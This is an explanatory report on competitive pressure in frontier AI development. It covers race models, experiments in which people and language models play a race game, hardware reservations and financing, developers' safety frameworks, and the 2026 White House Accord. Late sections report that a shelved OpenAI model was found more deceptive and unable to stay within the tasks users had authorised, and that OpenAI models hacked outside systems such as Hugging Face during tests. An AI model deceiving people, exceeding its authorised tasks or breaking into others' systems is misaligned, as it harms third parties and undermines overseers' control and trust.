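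A company may join a dangerous race because it can't escape the danger by staying out. Dziuda said in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Suppose a race among others carries a 60% risk of a disaster that would wipe out a company's $20 billion business, and the company could join without changing that risk. Staying out is worth $8 billion on average. Joining adds a one-in-ten chance at a $100 billion prize if there is no disaster, which raises the average to $12 billion. The company therefore joins, although it would have had $20 billion if nobody had raced. This could explain why some executives warn about AI and call for rules but keep investing, although people who only wanted to look responsible would do the same.

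In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner but doesn't always make it more dangerous. The risk falls when there are few competitors, because companies put enough of the extra resources into safety, and rises when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with few companies less safe.

Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager modelled the price of computing directly in 2023. They found that, among identical competitors, a higher price improves safety only if extra spending raises performance faster than it raises safety. A large enough subsidy to a single competitor can also make disaster very unlikely, since a company that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. In models like these, cheaper AI chips would speed up development, but they could either improve or reduce safety.

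### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantified the pressure to race. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slower development gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, so delay doesn't necessarily reduce the risk.

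A one-year head start raises a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize from 33% to 55% against two rivals that are level with each other. A three-week lead, about as long as Gemini 4 Carbon spent at the top of the rankings, would improve its odds against each rival by only about 5%.

Gan then works out how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts it. The measure of danger is cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk in each month. For a developer in a race, the required reduction is:

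**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

Take a case with three developers (N = 3) and a monthly discount rate (r) of 0.25%. The prize is half of what the developers stand to gain (π = 0.5), and κ, which measures how strongly a month's lead improves the odds, is 7.5%. The result is then about 8.3% a month. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of this, and wanting the money sooner accounts for 0.25. The other 0.5 points arise because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds. If all three developers had to follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profit, 0.25% would be enough.

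| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
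| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If developers already count all the danger they add, removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other, and neither alone would produce a speed close to that of the race.

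The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are not estimates of real risk. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose a value of κ that made them do so. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, not whether it is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average, and if it starts below about 12%, no value of κ fits. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, though these don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably be more dangerous.

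The common rule is extremely slow partly because developers in the model earn nothing from customers along the way, and because the rule gives no weight to the public's gain from having better AI sooner. The version with a 12-month limit is closer to what governments might consider, but it still leaves a 47% risk.

In Gan's model too, more competitors raise the chance of catastrophe, from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors slow down too. Gan is less optimistic about what one cautious company can achieve. In Gan's main case, when one developer cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the risk to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

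Raising every developer's safety budget from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, but developers respond by increasing capability research to 75%. Gan therefore expects audits like those in the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies to lower the risk without slowing the race. Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the race as much as a common rule, because nobody could get ahead. Developers would have little reason to publish voluntarily, and foreign competitors could use the findings too.

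### An experiment with people

All of these models assume that companies calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do when facing a similar choice. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

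Each player ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

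The winner then risked losing everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk, however often they had chosen Unsafe. In the table, the payoffs are calculated for a nine-round game, and the shares of Unsafe choices exclude the first round.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Payoff if both always choose Safe | Average payoff if both always choose Unsafe |
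|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, the players had no dilemma, since they did slightly better if both always chose Unsafe. At 60% and 90%, a pair that always chose Unsafe lost heavily. But a player whose opponent always played Safe could win a nine-round game by choosing Unsafe just once, at a risk of no more than 10%, which helps explain why so many players took the risk.

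Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

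The clearest pattern was that players responded to their opponents. Among players who were about level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. However, the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, found odds only 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

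The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% (p = 0.048), enough to raise a 50% probability to 57%. Without an adjustment for the player's first choice, the increase was 27% and not significant (p = 0.113). If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so confirming the effect of falling behind would require a new experiment.

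The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. Unlike in most of the formal models, the players didn't share the danger. They were anonymous, had no customers or regulators to worry about, and could win a few pounds. A company's executives have much more to lose and months to think, but they also answer to investors who may punish them for coming second.

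### Language models in the same game

Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same game. Each model played against copies of itself, producing 60 records of play, or 420 across all seven models. The paper compares these with the records of 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
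|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but no model reproduced the variety of human play. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns and found human play in all of them. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two patterns, both of which began with each side choosing Safe.

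Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the instructions described its executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position.

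It is also doubtful that all the models understood the game. The researchers tested this most thoroughly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the state of the race after a round only 22% of the time. Its choices also depended on the story around the game. When the researchers described the game as a technology race, the model never chose Unsafe at any level of risk, but under other stories with identical rules, it chose Unsafe up to about a third of the time.

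## How time pressure shows in the conduct of the largest developers

A developer that orders more chips every year may be racing its rivals, but growing customer demand alone could also explain the orders. Time pressure is the better explanation when the developer pays extra to get the same thing sooner, commits money before it knows what it will need, or drops a safety test it would otherwise have run.

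### Why developers reserve so far ahead

Large orders placed years ahead are weak evidence of a race, because even a company without rivals would have to order early. If demand doubles every year and a new data centre takes three years to build, the company must start building today for eight times its current demand. If the wait grows to four years, it must build for sixteen times.

A cost breakdown that Jensen Huang gave Stratechery helps explain what developers reserve first. A one-gigawatt site costs $50 to 60 billion, of which about $15 to 17 billion pays for land, power and the building. That leaves roughly $39 billion for chips and other equipment. At an interest rate of 10%, a building that sits empty for a month costs about $130 million. If the chips sit unused for a month instead, the interest is about $330 million, and chips with a useful life of five years also lose about $650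 million of their value. Getting the chips a month too early is about seven times as expensive as getting the building a month too early, so it makes sense to secure sites and power well in advance.

In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Stratechery that his greatest wish was for land, power and building shells to "get stood up faster". In August 2026 NVIDIA announced that it had secured all three in Ohio, through a partnership with the energy company SB Energy, to house its own chips. It would have little reason to do this if its customers could find sites in time.

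### How one reservation lengthens another company's wait

Huang said in March that nobody in the industry can double anything for a year or two. If so, a reservation mostly changes who gets the supply first. Suppose a factory makes 100 units a month and has orders for 300, so a new customer waits three months. If one developer reserves another 300, the next customer waits six months. That customer now has to plan for six months of growth instead of three and places a larger order, which lengthens the queue again. Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect, and it can make orders grow much faster than the number of people using AI.

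In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers a month, about 40% of world production of ordinary memory by common estimates. Letters of intent aren't orders, but other buyers still had good reason to sign contracts before the memory ran out. Prices rose steeply in the following months. Other AI companies were also buying more, so it is hard to say how much of the increase OpenAI caused.

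The best evidence that some reservations exceed real needs comes from AEP Ohio, a power company. In 2025 it had requests from data centres for about 30 gigawatts. Regulators then let it charge new data centres for at least 85% of the power they reserved, whether or not they used it, for up to 12 years. After that, requests fell by more than half, to about 13 gigawatts. Some of the projects that dropped out may have been real and moved to states with easier terms, and many came from speculators rather than from the largest developers.

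Nvidia benefits from such shortages. Stratechery's interviewer suggested that it benefited the most from scarcity because it had already secured its supplies. Huang didn't deny this, and said Nvidia was the largest company in the field and had planned well with a couple of hundred suppliers. Booking factory space can have denial value, much as buying a start-up can, because rivals can't use the space Nvidia has booked. But Nvidia would need most of its supplies for its own growing sales anyway, so the $390 billion it has committed to them doesn't measure how much it spends to hold rivals back.

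### Nvidia's investments in its customers

Many customers can't pay for so much equipment in advance, and Nvidia has begun to help them. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) describes a sharp rise in Nvidia's spending on shares of partners and customers in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. The $70 billion in the headline probably overstates this spending, because it includes $40.6 billion of marketable securities, a category that covers ordinary bonds, and Nvidia held far more bonds than listed shares at the end of that year. Another $17.5 billion went into securities that don't trade on a market, mostly stakes in private companies. The remaining $13 billion or so matches the cash Nvidia paid Groq at closing.

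The figures for the following six months are clearer, because Nvidia reports its purchases of shares in other companies separately. It bought $42.4 billion of them, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. This was two and a half times the price of the Groq deal and equal to 57% of the cash from Nvidia's operations. Nvidia also borrowed $24.9 billion. By July its stakes in listed and private companies were worth about $94 billion, though its accounts don't separate customers from suppliers and other partners.

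Critics call some of these deals circular. In November 2025, for example, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion and $5 billion, respectively, in Anthropic. Anthropic in turn promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity, running on Nvidia's chips, from Microsoft.

Investing in a developer that buys its chips can be very profitable for Nvidia. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost $2.5 billion to make. If the developer couldn't have bought them otherwise, Nvidia has in effect paid $2.5 billion for a $10 billion stake. If the developer would have bought the same chips anyway, Nvidia has only made an ordinary investment. In both cases Nvidia takes on more risk than its sales figures show, because if the developer fails, Nvidia loses both a customer and the value of its stake.

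Nvidia's investments in AI developers let them buy chips now instead of waiting until their revenue is large enough. The investments may also keep developers from choosing a rival's chips. Nvidia may want both effects, and may also simply believe that AI companies are good investments. So far the investments have paid off on paper, with gains of $23.7 billion in six months, about a sixth of Nvidia's profit before tax.

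In August 2026 Nvidia also announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up independent platforms for financing computing equipment. The aim is to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. At Huang's cost per site, that would pay for 8 to 10 gigawatts. Nvidia said the money would come over time and that the companies still had to sign definitive agreements.

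Nvidia's accounts show one small sign that its customers are short of cash. They owed Nvidia $63.1 billion in July, equal to about 60 days of sales, up from about 51 days in January. The rise could also have happened because Nvidia shipped more of its products towards the end of the quarter.

### Borrowing and the Bank of England's warning

The largest cloud companies have far more cash than the AI developers, but they are borrowing heavily too. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In November the Bank of England warned that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. It described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one part of the system was therefore more likely to spread.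 It added that share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI producing the expected profits.

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows why outsiders find such debts hard to assess. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture worth $27 billion to build it. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80%, and Meta rents the site. Meta can leave after four years, but it has promised to compensate the investors if it does so and the site has lost too much of its value. Meta therefore bears part of the risk that demand will fall, although most of the debt doesn't appear on its balance sheet as ordinary borrowing.

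Growing demand could explain all of this borrowing, because companies often borrow when they expect many more customers. The amount borrowed is better evidence of the danger if those forecasts are wrong than of time pressure. The Bank's warning applies whether the companies borrowed because of customers or because of rivals.

### What early buyers can lose

An early buyer loses money if customers don't come or if its chips become outdated sooner than planned. The $39 billion of equipment in a one-gigawatt site costs $7.8 billion a year if it stays useful for five years, and $13 billion a year if it stays useful for three. The extra $5.2 billion is about half of what an AI cloud earned per gigawatt in SemiAnalysis's first estimate.

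The cloud companies disagree about how long their equipment lasts. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. At about the same time, Meta extended its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years. Extending the estimate raises reported profit immediately because the company spreads the cost over more years.

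If demand falls, the buildings and power connections will probably remain useful, as did much of the fibre-optic cable from the 1990s telecoms boom, but they account for less than a third of the cost of a site. A company that waited could rent a finished building cheaply and fill it with newer chips.

The financial danger is greatest for developers that sign contracts on the basis of rapid growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2026 interview that a company that bought computing capacity for tenfold annual growth could go bankrupt if it grew only fivefold, because it would have twice as much as it could pay for. He gave this as a reason Anthropic bought less than its most optimistic forecasts would justify. Fear of losing money evidently slows the race for hardware somewhat.

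Commitments of this size can also affect decisions about safety. A developer with large fixed payments has to keep raising revenue, mainly through new models. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, and that infrastructure commitments tie up much of its cash. Both its revenue and its plans have grown enormously since then.

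### Four models in seven weeks, and one that OpenAI held back

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. This is very fast, but it shows little about how carefully Google tested the models, since a company can test several at once. The time from the end of training to release, and the number of planned tests left undone, would be better evidence of hurry.

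There is some evidence of time pressure at OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers only days to assess its new models, and that some had less than a week for o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 two years earlier said that testers then had six months. OpenAI said it had automated more of its testing, which could explain part of the difference. Having more customers wouldn't explain it, because that doesn't make shorter testing safe.

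OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is harder to characterise. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Saachi Jain, a safety chief at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

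Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI roughly $1.2 billion in revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by about $10 billion in the two months after it released GPT-5.6 in July. The estimate assumes that GPT-6.1 Astra would have produced a similar increase, and that shelving it delayed that increase by six weeks. Much of the July growth would have happened without a new model, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so the true cost was probably lower, though still large enough to make the decision more than symbolic.

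The decision came after OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems during tests, including those of Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a *New York Times* report on company emails from months before that incident. According to the report, staff raised concerns about security while executives pressed for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. The report appeared on 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra.

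OpenAI was unlikely to ignore the results of the alignment tests while reporters and regulators were watching. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, especially for businesses that want to leave an agent working alone. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence that a developer will accept a delay when safety, reputation and sales all favour one, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a dangerous model worked perfectly for its customers.

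### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will use. Several of these frameworks have allowed a developer to do less if its rivals do less. Developers revise the frameworks often, so the table gives the dates of the versions it compares.

| Developer and version | What changes the developer's duties | Conditions |
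|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
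| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer leads the race, or doesn't consider the risk of catastrophe significant | Anthropic publishes risk reports and aims to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | No set procedure |

Meta's February 2025 framework had a similar effect without a separate clause. It reserved its strictest measures for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so those measures would not apply if a rival's model already gave attackers the same help.

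OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of these, because it lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards only while they remain better than its rival's. Anthropic's 2026 version is a larger retreat, because it replaced a general promise to stop if safeguards were inadequate with a promise to delay under particular conditions. Such a promise would not require a developer in second place to slow down, however dangerous it thought its own model was, and in 2026 first place sometimes changed within three weeks.

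Developers defend these clauses by arguing that one company's caution achieves little if a rival has already released a model with the same dangers. The argument is reasonable for misuse, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon will choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Strengthening the safeguards on another model may therefore protect few people.

A rival's earlier release is a much weaker reason to relax safety rules when the danger is a model acting against its developers' wishes than when it is misuse. Suppose one developer's model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a second developer releases a model with the same independent risk. The total risk rises to 19%, so the second developer has nearly doubled the danger even though its rival moved first. Under a framework that accounted for this, a developer would relax only its rules on misuse, and only for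 dangers that the rival's model had actually made available.

Under these clauses, the developer that wants to release a model decides for itself whether a rival has moved first, often knowing little about the rival's safeguards. No developer seems to have announced that it has lowered its safeguards under such a clause. The clauses may mainly affect expectations. A developer that knows its rivals will relax their rules in response has less to gain from relaxing its own, but it also has less reason to believe that they will keep theirs.

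### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Huang signed for Nvidia, Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, chief executive Sundar Pichai for Google and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

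Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
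3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Under the third layer, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), auditors assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". Each company decides what it intends, so weak controls that work as designed would pass. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or show them to a rival. In the race models, inspection makes it easier for competitors to slow down only if they learn the results.

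The Accord has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Martin points out in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt the four layers. They use the firmer "will" once, to promise regular meetings on safety standards. Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies over foreign investment, where the law requires terms that the government can verify and enforce. The Accord does not meet that standard, and Martin also finds it less detailed than the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

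Even so, the promise to meet could prove important. Competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, because they would be limiting what they offer customers. In September, Amodei had asked the government to waive those rules for safety work. Martin thinks companies could read Trump's signature as a sign that federal enforcers would not object, although the text doesn't settle whether they would.

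In December the signatories accepted deadlines for the first time. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the White House published the deadlines after the companies met its AI task force. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it now owns.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
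| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A published plan and timetable for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic company standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has acted. But they don't set a date for the auditors to finish, and no company has promised to hold back a model until the auditors are done. A developer could hire an auditor in December, release a new model in January and receive the first findings in the summer.

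### Reactions to the Accord

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called it "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks already treated it as a success. Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. That is partly true for defects that customers notice, but the two do conflict when a test takes two months and finds nothing.

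Outside the companies, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the Accord as a step towards industry self-regulation but noted unanswered questions. Londono works at the Cato Institute, which generally favours limited government. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards for them, but the question is a good one. Accountants who audit US public companies answer to a regulator, but AI developers can choose and pay their auditors without such oversight.

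Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on technology and society at Harvard, went further, saying that only liability, regulation and a change in race dynamics would reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. This fits Gan's model, in which audits can lower the risk but don't slow the race.

Microsoft also wants binding rules. *AI Safety Can't Wait*, which it published in December 2026, describes a race with "no clear finish line" and no rules. The paper calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a discussion about banning the most dangerous capabilities. Microsoft earns much of its AI revenue from other developers' models, so such tests would probably cost it less than they would cost OpenAI or Anthropic. That could explain its position, but so could a fear that rivals would ignore voluntary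 limits.

### Does competition erode caution?

There is a good case that time pressure affects how the largest developers behave. OpenAI's executives reportedly pressed for speed despite warnings, testers have had less time, and Anthropic has made its promise to delay depend on whether it is ahead. In Martin's economic explanation, a developer has a business reason to move money and computing power from capability to safety only when extra safety work is at least as profitable as extra capability work. Until then, executives can sincerely believe that everyone should slow down and still not do so themselves.

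Customers, reputation and the courts may also hold developers back. OpenAI shelved a model it could have sold. Basu reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may not have cost much, since OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors then. Still, a listed company faces more pressure from shareholders each quarter, so staying private could make it easier to withhold a model.

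Liability is also beginning to matter. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is responsible even though its model acted autonomously. Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Companies preparing to list their shares have to disclose such risks, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic has become more careful. Damages would have to be large to change a release date. A one-in-ten chance of paying $1 billion costs $100 million on average, much less than the revenue OpenAI may have lost by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

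The order of events at OpenAI supports the first case. Staff raised warnings when a delay would have had no visible benefit, and executives reportedly overrode them. The company became stricter after its models had broken into other companies' systems and the break-ins were publicly known. Reputation and liability seem to restrain developers, but mostly after something has gone wrong, so they offer little protection against an irreparable accident.

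One company's recent history is limited evidence, and the public record is selective. Unhappy employees tell reporters about warnings that executives ignored, and companies announce some of the delays that make them look responsible. Outsiders usually don't find out when a safety team asks for two more weeks and gets them.
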